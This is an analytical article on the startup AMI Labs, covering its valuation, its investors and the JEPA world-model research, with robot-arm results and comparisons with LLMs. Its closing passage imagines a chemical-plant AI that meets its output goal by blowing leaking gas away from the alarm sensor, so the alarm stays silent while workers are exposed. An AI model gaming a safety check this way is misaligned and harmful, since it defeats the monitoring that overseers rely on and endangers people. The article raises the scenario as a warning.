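Etzioni offered a strong counterexample to his own argument. OpenAI was also a research lab without a hit product until it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it became one of the most valuable companies in the world. An investor who refused to back any lab without a product would not have joined Microsoft when it invested $1 billion in 2019, and would have missed a very large return. Radical Ventures, which invests in neolabs, calls OpenAI and Anthropic "the existence proofs" for companies of this kind.

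An existence proof shows that something can happen, but not how often it does. Etzioni's own wording was more careful. He said OpenAI showed what a lab could become "with the right product". OpenAI also raised its money in stages. By the time of Microsoft's first investment, it had spent more than three years on research and had published GPT-2, an early language model. It began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Microsoft announced a much larger investment, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023, after ChatGPT had become hugely popular. Most of the money therefore came after investors could see results, which is what critics of the neolabs want.

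AMI resembles the OpenAI of 2019 in some respects. It got about the same amount of money, and its founders also brought years of earlier research, though they had done it at Meta. But as of March 2026, AMI had not released a model of its own that outsiders could try, as OpenAI had with GPT-2.

### Would one winner have to be worth $1.3 trillion?

Etzioni also calculated that if eleven of the twelve labs end up worthless and investors want ten times their money, the survivor must be worth about $1.3 trillion. That is ten times the labs' combined valuation of $127 billion, and it is correct if investors spread their money in proportion to each lab's valuation. For example, an investor who paid $1.27 billion for 1% of every lab would need 1% of the survivor to be worth $12.7 billion, which would make the whole company worth $1.27 trillion.

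Few investors buy that way. Suppose a fund instead puts $10 million into each of the twelve labs, $120 million in total. A tenfold return is $1.2 billion, all of which has to come from the one winner, so that $10 million stake must grow to 120 times its original value. A lab with the average valuation, about $10.6 billion, would again have to reach $1.27 trillion. AMI started lower, at a post-money valuation of $4.53 billion, so it would have to reach about $544 billion.

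The table shows what AMI would have to be worth for three kinds of investor if it were the only success. It includes a threefold return because a venture fund that triples its investors' money has generally done very well.

| What the investor bought | Needed for 3 times the money | Needed for 10 times the money |
|---|---|---|
| AMI alone | $13.6 billion | $45.3 billion |
| Equal sums in all twelve labs | $163 billion | $544 billion |
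| The same percentage of all twelve labs | $381 billion | $1.27 trillion |

These amounts assume that AMI never issues another share, which is unrealistic for a company that plans years of expensive research. If it sold a 20% stake in each of three later rounds, the March investors' stake would shrink to 51% of its original size. The $544 billion would then rise to about $1.06 trillion, not far below Etzioni's number.

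If the other eleven labs all gave investors their money back, as Inflection roughly did, the return AMI needs would fall surprisingly little, to 109 times its entry price, or $494 billion. It would fall much further if more labs succeeded. With three equal successes among the twelve, each of the three would need to return 40 times its entry price, which for AMI means $181 billion.

$1.3 trillion is a fair estimate of what investors in the group as a whole need from a single winner, but it overstates what a fund with equal stakes needs from AMI. Even the lower figures would be very hard to reach. Whether the price was wrong also depends on how likely AMI is to reach them, and the company's supporters and critics disagree mainly about that likelihood.

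### LeCun's own bubble warning

In June 2026, three months after AMI Labs' funding round, LeCun himself warned of a bubble. He told CNBC, as TechSpot reported, that AI companies were raising their prices while the cost of running their models fell too slowly. "All of those companies are losing money," he said, and investors were in effect paying for most people's use of AI. He predicted "a big bubble explosion" unless labs like OpenAI and Anthropic charged more or cut their costs.

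Some evidence supported his worry. SpaceX's AI business, which includes Elon Musk's xAI, had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of the year, according to TechSpot. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called the cost of AI for businesses a "huge issue".

LeCun was hardly a neutral observer, since his company is trying to build world models. eWeek's *LeCun Calls Musk’s xAI a ‘Failure’, Warns of AI Bubble Burst* reported that, in the same interview, he said he didn't expect general, reliable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) until they were based on such models. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, made the connection in the headline "He's also selling the alternative." Gizmodo's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI a ‘Failure’*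 remarked that LeCun was free to criticize everyone else because his own project was so young that "no one expects much of it yet", although AMI's investors, who had just paid $1.03 billion, presumably expected a lot.

LeCun's warning is not a good answer to people who thought AMI was overpriced. He objected that investors were covering the losses of LLM companies that had customers and revenue, but investors were covering all of AMI's costs. An LLM company in trouble can raise its prices, which AMI couldn't do without a product.

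The difference between the two kinds of loss partly favors AMI. If a company loses money each time someone uses its chatbot, its losses grow as it becomes more popular, and it may need new investors every year to keep going. A research lab can set its budget in advance, and AMI could make its money last for years without raising more.

That would let AMI survive a crash, and perhaps hire researchers more cheaply during one. But it wouldn't protect AMI's valuation, which could be part of the same bubble LeCun describes. If LLM companies fell sharply, Nvidia and other investors that back both them and AMI would have less to spend, and buyers in AMI's next round would compare it with labs whose valuations had just dropped.

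## Why did investors and supporters think the company worth the price?

Several of AMI's investors published their reasons for wanting to own part of the company, but none showed how they arrived at the $3.5 billion valuation. They also had a financial interest in making the deal look wise.

Nick Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, judged in *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round* (2026) that investors were paying mainly for "scientific credibility and long-term option value". Option value is the value of being able to profit later if things go well, while risking only the money already invested. Patience thought this was a reasonable way to see the price, but warned that AMI would be under pressure to show progress when it next raised money. He held no shares in AMI, though Futurum works for many technology companies, including some that the analysis covers.

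### The people

Settle and Deveney (2026) wrote in *Investing in AMI* that Greycroft, one of the five lead investors, believed in world models but that "our conviction stems from the dynamism of this ambitious team". They praised LeCun's decades of research and LeBrun's "commercial discipline". In *Why we backed Yann Lecun's $1B seed round*, Michael Stothard explained why firstminute capital, a London fund that normally backs founders raising $2 million to $3 million, had joined a billion-dollar round. "In the end, venture is a people game," he wrote, giving the team as the first of three reasons.

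At least three of the five lead investors had a business tie to AMI's founders before the round. Cathay Innovation and HV Capital had invested in Nabla, LeBrun's previous company, as had firstminute. LeCun and Laurent Solly sit on the advisory board of Hiro Capital, whose managing partner, Luke Alvarez, said the firm got "an early heads up" that LeCun was leaving Meta, according to Tech.eu's *Hiro Capital boss on LeCun, Clegg, and AI investing* (2026).

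Cathay Innovation had watched LeBrun run a company for years, which gave it information an outsider can't easily get. That partly answers the complaint that investors in new labs do little more than read résumés. Denis Barrier, Cathay's chief executive, said in its announcement that the first discussion of AMI "wasn't a pitch" but a conversation between partners. That trust is a good reason to expect honesty from LeBrun, but people who trust each other may not bargain very hard, so it is weak evidence that anyone tested the price.

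Alexander Joël-Carbonell, a partner at HV Capital, said in the firm's *World Models* that AMI's researchers had all given up excellent pay at OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook and were "not doing this for the money". They know the field well, so their willingness to risk their careers on AMI is some evidence in its favor. His claim about money is less convincing, because new labs usually pay researchers partly in shares. A 0.5% stake in the company before the deal would have been worth $17.5 million on paper.

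If the team justifies the price, investors also need it to stay and concentrate on AMI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* that LeCun became a partner in August 2026 at 224 Ventures, a fund with more than $100 million that invests in young AI companies. He was already a professor and an adviser to at least two other funds. The forecasting firm FutureSearch, which has no declared stake in AMI, counted this as only a mild risk in *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, because LeBrun already ran the company day to day. That seems fair, although LeCun's name did more than anyone else's to raise the money.

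### More buyers than shares

AMI sought €500 million and raised about €890 million. Hiro Capital (2026) called the round "heavily oversubscribed", meaning investors asked for more shares than AMI was selling. Company filings show that AMI closed the round in two and a half weeks, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI*. The same filings show the round was about 94% full, which seems odd for an oversubscribed deal, but French Tech Journal thought the gap was probably technical.

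Talks had been going on since December, so the speed is less impressive than it looks. Two weeks before the announcement, *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) reported that Cathay, Greycroft and Hiro were already planning to invest.

Heavy demand shows that AMI could raise at least €890 million at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, but the investors could all have been wrong about what the company was worth. The demand also doesn't show how much higher the price could have gone, because AMI met the excess mainly by selling more shares. Oversubscription overstates demand, because investors in popular rounds tend to ask for more than they want, expecting to receive only part of it.

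Two investors disclosed what they paid. Hiro put in about €50 million, the largest investment its newest fund makes, and SBVA (2026), a venture firm in Seoul, put in €30 million from three funds. At a post-money valuation of about €3.9 billion, Hiro bought roughly 1.3% of AMI. Hiro was aiming to raise more than €500 million for its fund, so it may have committed close to a tenth of the fund to AMI.

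However, the investment could also help Hiro attract founders and investors. Hiro was still raising that fund in March, and AMI was the fund's first investment. Alvarez told Tech.eu that "amazing AI entrepreneurs" wanted to work with the firm because of LeCun. A famous investment can help a venture firm in this way for years before anyone knows whether it made money, so a firm can sensibly pay more than it expects to get back from the shares alone.

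Interest in world models was also rising. Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) reported that by June LeCun was complaining on a podcast that "world model" was "quickly becoming a buzzword". Patience did not think momentum explained AMI's round, and called the group of investors "carefully constructed", but expected the first real market test to come with the next round, when investors would have research results to judge.

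### What a billion dollars pays for

AMI's supporters could also argue that the research is expensive. If AMI spread the money over five years, it could spend $206 million a year. Employing 50 people at an average cost of $1 million each would leave $156 million a year for computing. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour for each advanced chip, that would keep about 5,900 chips running around the clock, while the largest AI companies train on hundreds of thousands.

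By that standard a billion dollars isn't extravagant. It also gives AMI time. FutureSearch estimated that the money could support 30 to 50 people for years, and LeBrun had said openly that AMI would not earn revenue within six months. A lab that had to raise money every year would be tempted to drop its long-term research for whatever made the best demonstration.

The cost of AMI's experiment explains why the round was large, but to justify the valuation, supporters need a reason to expect large profits. If AMI needed twice as many chips, it would have to raise more money, probably at a higher valuation, though its prospects would be no better.

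### Shareholders who might become customers

Investors and supporters most often cited the model's potential uses in industry. Factories, vehicles and robots produce streams of video and sensor readings, and an AI model that could predict what happens next would be useful in all of them. Stothard cited an estimate by Nvidia that "physical AI", meaning AI that works in the real world, is a $100 trillion market. That is close to the world's annual economic output, so the estimate can only reflect the size of the industries AI might affect, not what they would pay for an AI model. Nvidia also has a strong incentive to choose a large number, because it sells the chips and owns part of AMI.

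The investor list is better evidence. Samsung and the venture arms of Toyota and the shipping group CMA CGM all invested, and all three groups have businesses that could use AMI's technology. SBVA, another investor, plans to arrange trials with large Asian companies. One of the funds it invested through is backed by Coupang, a Korean online retailer with a huge delivery network, and Doosan, an industrial group that makes robots.

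These connections could get AMI a meeting, and perhaps the training and testing data that many startups struggle to obtain. But they are not orders, and the team that invests is often not the one that buys factory software. If Toyota or Samsung becomes a customer, it might not have bought the product without owning shares, so a sale to a carmaker with no stake in AMI would be more convincing.

There is some evidence that industrial customers want this kind of prediction. In IBM's *Beyond language*, IBM engineer Anuradha Bhamidipaty pointed out that a language model can describe how a type of machine usually fails, but can't reliably predict whether a particular repair decision will make a particular machine fail. IBM has worked on a system for predicting maintenance with the Danish company that manages the Øresund Bridge. IBM sells this sort of software, so it isn't a neutral source. Its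 example also weakens the case for AMI, because it suggests that buyers can already get narrower tools from a supplier they know. Patience doubted that robotics, wearables or industrial control could adopt AMI's models soon.

### Nabla, the first partner

When AMI raised the money, its one named partner was Nabla, which makes an AI assistant that writes up doctors' notes. More than 150 health systems and provider groups use the assistant. On 18 December 2025, Nabla (2025) announced an "exclusive strategic partnership" that gives Nabla first access to AMI's world models.

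On paper this looks like early demand from a real business. The two companies are so closely connected, though, that it proves very little about what an independent customer would do:

- LeBrun co-founded Nabla and ran it until he moved to AMI. The same announcement made him Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist.
- LeCun was a founding investor in Nabla and has advised it for years.
- Cathay Innovation and HV Capital, which co-led AMI's round, own shares in Nabla too.

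Becher said Nabla got preferential access in exchange for supporting LeBrun's move. If so, the partnership partly compensated Nabla for losing its chief executive. Neither company has published a price, a minimum purchase or a delivery date.

The deal could even leave AMI worse off. If "exclusive" means that AMI can't supply Nabla's competitors, it has given up much of the market for medical software before finding out what that market would pay. Of AMI's investors, only those who also own part of Nabla would get some of that value back.

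Nabla is still useful as a place to test AMI's models, because doctors already use its software every day. *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* (Groll, Raison and Lebrun, 2026) said Nabla would combine AMI's models with LLMs, so AMI's models wouldn't have to do the whole job. According to Becher, LeBrun thought in February that the first usable technology was about a year away, which would be early 2027. A working feature in Nabla's software would be the first sign that AMI's research can work outside the laboratory, even if the first company to use it was a friendly one.

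### The odds an investor needs

These reasons are all about whether AMI might succeed. Whether $3.5 billion was a sensible price depends on how likely success is and how much it would be worth. The following example combines the two, using illustrative numbers that don't come from AMI or its investors.

An investor who put in $1 million in March, at the post-money valuation of $4.53 billion, owns about 0.0221% of AMI. If later rounds dilute that stake by 30%, to about 0.0155%, it would be worth about $15.5 million if AMI reached a value of $100 billion. If the only other outcome were complete failure, the investor would need about a 6.5% chance of success to break even on average, and about 19% to triple the money.

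| If AMI succeeds, it is worth | Return on each dollar invested | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed for an expected threefold return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $3.09 | 32% | 97% |
| $100 billion | $15.45 | 6.5% | 19% |
| $500 billion | $77.26 | 1.3% | 3.9% |

If success meant becoming a $20 billion company, an investor hoping to triple their money would have to be almost certain that AMI would succeed. So AMI's price makes sense mainly to people who think it could become one of the world's largest technology companies. That helps explain the investors' grand language. Pascal Cagni, the founder of another investor, C4 Ventures, spoke of "global champions", and Stothard thought AMI could become one of the most important technology companies in the world.

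Breaking even is also a low standard for an investment that may be locked up for ten years. Tripling the money in that time is a return of 11.6% a year, not much more than the long-run return on ordinary US shares, which anyone can sell in a day.

But it is too pessimistic to assume that investors would lose everything if AMI failed. French Tech Journal concluded from the filings that AMI gave its investors "standard protections". In venture deals, these usually include a liquidation preference, the right to be paid first in a sale. If a failed AMI returned half of the investors' money, the chance of success needed to break even would fall from 6.5% to 3.3% for a $100 billion outcome, and from 32% to 19% for a $20 billion one.

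Nobody has published an estimate of AMI's chance of becoming a $100 billion company that would show whether 6.5% is plausible. FutureSearch gave a 15% chance that a world model would beat the best LLMs on a recognized benchmark before 2028, but winning a benchmark wouldn't be enough to make AMI worth $100 billion, and failing to win one by then wouldn't rule it out. Its median forecast for AMI's first public release was May 2028. It forecast that AMI's most likely valuation at the end of 2027 would be $4.5 billion, with an 80% range of $4.4 billion to $18.5 billion. FutureSearch admits to believing in LLMs, so it may be underrating AMI.

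The top of that range would roughly quadruple the March investors' money on paper, before dilution, and AMI might still have no product. FutureSearch said that AMI looked cheap next to comparable labs, since Safe Superintelligence had gone from $5 billion to $32 billion in under a year. An investor who expects that to happen again doesn't need to judge whether world models work, as long as the next investor believes they do. Critics of the boom had objected to that reasoning.

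### Insurance against being wrong about LLMs

An investor with a lot of money in LLM companies might accept worse odds than these. Suppose a fund has $1 billion in such companies and sees a 5% chance that world models will replace LLMs, which would cost it $600 million. If it puts $40 million into AMI, and AMI is worth $100 billion when that happens, the stake pays about $618 million and covers the loss. On average the fund loses about $9 million on AMI, because 5% is below the break-even chance, but it might accept that as the price of insurance against the larger loss.

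Some of AMI's backers are in roughly this position. According to French Tech Journal's *AMI Labs* tracker, the venture firm Headline also owns part of Mistral, the French LLM company. Nvidia's business depends heavily on companies that train LLMs. Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures, who has backed other world-model companies, told the Associated Press that he expected "many different types of models" rather than one that does everything. But Cathay, Greycroft, Hiro and HV did not describe their investments as hedges. Alvarez came closest when he told Tech.eu that he saw little opportunity left in new competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic, though that is a reason to invest elsewhere rather than to hedge.

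The insurance also pays out only if world models replace LLMs and AMI builds the successful ones, ahead of Google DeepMind, World Labs and everyone else. LeBrun said in July 2026 that world models would complement LLMs rather than replace them, according to FutureSearch. If he is right, AMI and the LLM companies could all do well, but AMI would be another bet on AI and not much of a hedge.

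## Is the technical bet strong enough to support the price?

The research behind AMI includes a model, built by LeCun and colleagues at Meta, that can pick up and move objects in laboratories absent from its training data. That result is a good reason to fund more of the work but doesn't justify a $3.5 billion valuation on its own. The models still fail when small details change, rivals are also building world models, and in 2026 LLMs did things that LeCun's argument seemed to rule out.

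### What LeCun claims

LeCun told MIT Technology Review in January 2026 that it was "simply false" that larger LLMs would eventually reach human-level intelligence, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In his view, LLMs know only text, so they don't really reason or plan, and they can't foresee the consequences of their actions. At a Paris conference in July, he called LLMs useful but said they would not lead to real intelligence, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

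Some of these claims could be true while others are false. LLMs might reason very well about mathematics and still be unable to run a factory robot. They might also fall short of human-level intelligence, and JEPA might too. An investor in AMI needs JEPA to work, but doesn't need LLMs to fail at everything.

LeCun's main argument is that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large LLM gets from all its training text. Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* includes his figure that a child of that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, that comes to roughly 115 terabytes. The child has learned from this data that cups fall and balls roll.

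The comparison shows that video contains a lot of material that LLMs trained on text never get. It is weaker evidence of how much a model can learn from that material, because consecutive moments of video are nearly identical and text is much denser. Blind children also learn how objects behave, so the number of bytes reaching the eyes can't be what matters most.

Some LLM researchers share LeCun's doubts. Louis Castricato began to feel he was hitting a dead end after more than seven years of studying LLMs, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

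### How JEPA works

A video generator predicts the next image in full, though much of it is unpredictable and unimportant, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. JEPA predicts a summary of the image, which can omit such details.

It uses two neural networks. The encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers called a representation. The predictor uses that representation to estimate the representation of something missing, such as a hidden part of the video or the next frame. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the gap between that estimate and what the encoder produces from the real missing part.

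Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give a simple version for a model that also takes actions into account:

representation now = encoder(frame now)

estimated next representation = predictor(representation now, action)

prediction error = squared distance between the estimated and actual next representations

Suppose the encoder represents a robot's gripper as (2, 5). The robot moves, and the predictor estimates (3, 5), but the encoder represents the real next frame as (3, 6). The squared distance between the two is 1, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it.

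A JEPA model can easily reach zero prediction error without learning anything about the world. If the encoder turns every frame into (0, 0), the predictor can always output (0, 0) and be correct. Researchers call this representational collapse, and much of the work on JEPA has gone into preventing it.

One solution is to use an encoder already trained for another purpose and leave it unchanged, so that it can't collapse. Another, which Meta used, is to take the targets from a second encoder whose settings are a slow-moving average of the first one's. Training never directly adjusts the second encoder to make the targets easier to predict. This second method works in practice, though Maes and colleagues point out that there is limited theory to explain why.

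LeWorldModel uses a more direct method. It measures the representations along 1,024 random directions and checks whether the values in each direction form a bell curve. If every frame has the same representation, the values form a single spike, and the model gets a large penalty. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a small multiple of this penalty.

### How the model chooses an action

A trained predictor can estimate what an action would lead to, but something still has to pick the action. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, did this by giving a robot a picture of the result they wanted. At each step, the system:

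1. encodes the current camera image and the goal picture
2. generates 800 possible actions at random
3. predicts the representation that each action would lead to
4. keeps the actions whose predicted results are closest to the goal, generates 800 more like them, and repeats this ten times
5. carries out the resulting action, takes a new camera image and starts again

Planning again after every action limits the damage from bad predictions. If the gripper ends up 2 centimeters left of where the model predicted, the next plan starts from its actual position.

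None of this requires training for the particular task. In principle, a different goal picture is enough to produce a different behavior, so the approach might appeal to a manufacturer whose tasks keep changing.

### What the robot arms could do

Meta's researchers first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings and used the resulting model to control arms in two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations and was first trained on over a million recorded robot movements. The table gives average success rates over ten trials of each task in each laboratory.

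| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This is impressive for so little robot data, and it is the best published evidence for AMI's approach. But with only twenty trials, a measured rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Oddly, the model also did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp. Chance may explain part of this, but the researchers also gave the robot two intermediate pictures in the longer task, one showing the object in the gripper and one showing it near its destination.

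That help matters because whoever broke the task into stages and supplied a picture of each did a good part of the planning. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. They acknowledged that as plans get longer, prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. Cosmos took four minutes per action and never succeeded with either object. V-JEPA 2 also considered ten times as many candidates in each round, so it evaluated each one about 150 times faster. The comparison is a little unfair to Cosmos, because they knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

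Even at 16 seconds per step, the computer spent almost five minutes planning the 18 steps it took to pick up and place an object. At an 80% success rate, a robot that tried to move 1,000 cups a day would fail 200 times. Faster chips and better planning should help, but no manufacturer could use a robot like this yet.

Two of the paper's 29 authors, LeCun and Michael Rabbat, later co-founded AMI. The work belongs to Meta, but it shows what some of AMI's founders can do with a large team.

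AMI's money could pay for bigger models, and some evidence suggests that size helps. When Assran and colleagues enlarged their encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), its average accuracy on six video and image recognition tests rose by 1.5 percentage points. More data, longer training and higher-resolution video brought the total gain to 4 points, for an average accuracy of 88.2%. The improvement was steady, but it did not resemble the sudden new abilities that made investors excited about larger LLMs.

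### Failing when the background changes color

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, is much smaller. It has 15 million parameters and can be trained on a single chip in a few hours. It also plans up to 48 times faster than a comparable model built on a large pretrained vision system.

Its results depend on the task. In May, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested it against several other methods in simulation. It succeeded 94% of the time at pushing a T-shaped block into position, slightly ahead of the model with the pretrained vision system, at 92%. When a simulated arm had to move a cube, it succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 86% for the model with pretrained vision and 84% for a simple program that imitates expert demonstrations.

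The same paper then changed how the block-pushing task looked. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 50.8% to 6% when the background color changed, to 22% when the block's color changed, and to 12% when the block's shape changed. Changing a color doesn't alter the physics of pushing, so the model must have tied what it learned about movement to irrelevant details of the picture, even though ignoring such details is supposed to be JEPA's great advantage.

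The models' prediction errors were also about the same size in plans that succeeded and plans that failed. Labs train JEPA models to reduce prediction error, so a lab could keep lowering that error without getting a robot that works more often.

Researchers can work on this problem, and LeCun's university group has started. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model, developed with LeCun, that adapts during planning when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected.

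### The proof, and what it means for factories

The other paper from late May, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026), is a mathematical proof about when a JEPA model is certain to recover the real quantities behind its input. For a simple robot arm, these might be the angles of its two joints. A camera records only pixels, but planning is much easier if the model's representation contains the angles in undistorted form.

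Researchers have proved that LeJEPA, a version of JEPA that uses the bell-curve penalty, recovers the hidden quantities in simplified worlds, apart from a rotation, if those quantities change independently of each other and each follows a bell curve. They also proved that no other distribution gives the same guarantee.

LeJEPA looks for features that stay similar from one moment to the next. Suppose a joint angle follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.9 with its value a moment later. A feature that copies the angle also has a correlation of 0.9. A feature based on the angle's square has 0.9², or 0.81, and one based on its cube has about 0.73. Any distortion lowers the correlation, so LeJEPA favors the undistorted copy. With other distributions, some distorted feature can do at least as well.

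Klindt and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-joint arm. When they drew the joint angles from bell curves, LeJEPA recovered up to 95% of their variation. When they used the movements of an arm that was pursuing goals, it never recovered more than 50%.

This could be a problem for AMI's intended customers. A factory robot repeats a small set of goal-directed movements all day, so its recordings are the less useful kind. The paper suggests collecting data from movement closer to random exploration, but few plant managers will let a robot arm move randomly near expensive equipment.

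*TECH-EXTRA*, a June newsletter article, went too far in arguing that the proof shows world models have "a boundary the capital has not priced". The theorem gives conditions under which one version of JEPA is guaranteed to work, but a method can work well without a guarantee. V-JEPA 2 prevents collapse differently and moved real cups without such a proof.

Tech Times called the two May papers the first rigorous public signal about the science behind AMI's valuation. But neither lists AMI as an affiliation, and LeCun signed both as a professor at New York University, so they are evidence about the general approach. AMI's own progress is harder to judge. In September, Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

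### Rivals have world models too

AMI also has to beat its rivals. Techstrong's *From Words to Worlds* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Meta, Runway, World Labs and Waymo among its competitors. Many of them generate video or 3D scenes, which LeCun thinks is wasteful.

Decent evidence supports AMI Labs' technical bet. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey, reports that the leading video generators understand physics poorly, and that how realistic a video looks has no relation to how correct its physics is. A generator can therefore produce a beautiful video of a movement that would fail on a real robot. Another survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), cites a study which found that training a model to predict, rather than to reconstruct images, makes its representations useful for choosing actions. Generating video is also expensive. *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting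 billions on 'world models'* (Goldman, 2026) reports that one model from the startup Odyssey needs an Nvidia chip costing up to $40,000 for each user.

AMI's Pascale Fung says JEPA has a structural advantage over generative models, as reported in 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. But that advantage may shrink, because some robotics researchers now use a video model's internal features to choose actions without generating the whole video. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) says this can substantially reduce computation. A company with a good video generator could get much of JEPA's speed this way while keeping what the generator learned from huge amounts of video.

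According to Techstrong, no model scored above 52% on a 2026 test of whether models understand what would happen if something in a scene were different. No company is close to solving this problem, so AMI could still be first, though several of its rivals have far more money and computing power.

### Who had the ideas first?

Several people dispute how much of this began with LeCun. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on such systems since 1990, accused LeCun in a published response to his 2022 plan of rehashing decades of earlier research without citing it. The same year, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, complained that LeCun was presenting some of Marcus's long-standing criticisms as new after having dismissed them.

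Schmidhuber has a reasonable case about world models in general. Goldman traces many current efforts to a 2018 paper by Schmidhuber and David Ha, in which an AI system practiced inside its own simulation of a game. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, traces the work further back, to 1975 research on planning and control. LeCun doesn't claim to have started from nothing, and the headline on his September talk in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* says that JEPA did not come out of nowhere.

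Whether the basic idea behind world models is decades old matters a lot for scientific credit but very little for AMI's price, because investors weren't buying a patent on it. If the idea is that old, though, they should ask why it would succeed now. The best answer is that researchers now have millions of hours of video, much faster chips and better ways to prevent collapse, but all of these are also available to AMI's competitors.

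### Do LLMs already contain world models?

*From Tokens to States* (2026) replies directly to LeCun that an LLM can represent the world internally even though its output is text. Its main example is OthelloGPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model's internal activity still encodes which squares hold which pieces. The paper concludes that LeCun has confused how an LLM communicates with what it represents, and that JEPA is one end of a spectrum that also includes LLMs.

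The Othello result shows that a system trained only on symbols can represent more than the symbols. But Othello has exact rules and only 64 squares, and the list of moves fully determines the position on the board. A written description of a warehouse leaves out most of the information a robot would need to work there.

Many LLMs now take in images as well as text. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* that such models show potential as general-purpose world models. *Semantic Tube Prediction* added a JEPA-style objective to LLM training, and the resulting models matched the accuracy of ordinary LLMs with a sixteenth of the training data. If JEPA's best ideas also improve LLMs, the companies that sell LLMs can use those ideas too.

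### What LLMs did in 2026

LeCun's claim that LLMs can't reason or plan looks much weaker than it did in March, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3. The test puts players in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so they can't do well without working out what their actions lead to. People could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

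Also in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that both proofs came with versions a computer can check. Proving a result like this takes a long chain of correct reasoning.

LeCun could reply that these systems are no longer pure text predictors, because their makers also train them by trial and error. That reply may rescue the narrow claim that scale alone isn't enough, but it doesn't help AMI much, because the companies that sell LLMs built these systems without switching to JEPA.

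The proofs and ARC-AGI-3 scores don't measure how well an AI can control robots or machinery. An AI working on mathematics can try thousands of arguments, discard the bad ones without harm, and get a definite answer from a proof checker. A robot arm sees only part of the scene, has to act within a fraction of a second, and can't undo a mistake such as dropping a cup. AMI could therefore still be right about factories even if LeCun is wrong about LLMs. But it would then be a company selling control systems to industry against strong competition, and investors who paid for the only route to human-level intelligence would have overpaid.

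## Why did Shelly Palmer welcome the company and fear its technology?

Most of the argument over AMI's technology was about whether it would work, but Shelly Palmer found both possibilities frightening. Palmer is a professor of advanced media at Syracuse University and runs a technology consulting firm. "I love this journey, but the tech also terrifies me," he wrote in a March 2026 post about the company. He couldn't decide which was worse, AI that "fundamentally misunderstands how the world works" or AI that "actually understands the world completely". Rohit Bhargava quoted the passage in *The AI Startup That Raised $1B While Betting Against Generative AI*.

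Palmer liked AMI's direction. But he went too far in arguing that world models capture causes while LLMs capture correlations, and in thinking that AMI's success or failure would settle whether the whole industry had taken the wrong direction.

### Fear of error and fear of capability

An AI that completely understood the world would not do harm through misunderstanding, but it could still do harm because somebody wanted it to, or because it was extremely good at a badly chosen task. Technical success would therefore reduce fear of the technology's mistakes but increase fear of what it can do.

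A world model's error could hurt a hospital patient. LeCun has suggested using a world model to plan treatment that controls a patient's blood sugar, according to Gamble, who interviewed him for *AI for the Real World*. Suppose a patient's level is 240 milligrams per deciliter and the target is 120. The model has learned that each unit of insulin lowers the level by 30, so the system gives four units. But this patient's kidneys are failing and clear insulin slowly, so each unit lowers the level by 50. The patient ends up at 40, which is low enough to cause a seizure.

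A hypothetical chemical plant with a nearly perfect model illustrates the fear of capability. The manager asks the system for as much output as possible without setting off the gas alarm. Using the model's predictions of how air moves through the building, the system finds a fan setting that blows leaking gas away from the sensor, a setting it would have missed with a worse model. Output rises and the alarm stays silent, but the workers breathe the gas, even though every prediction was correct.

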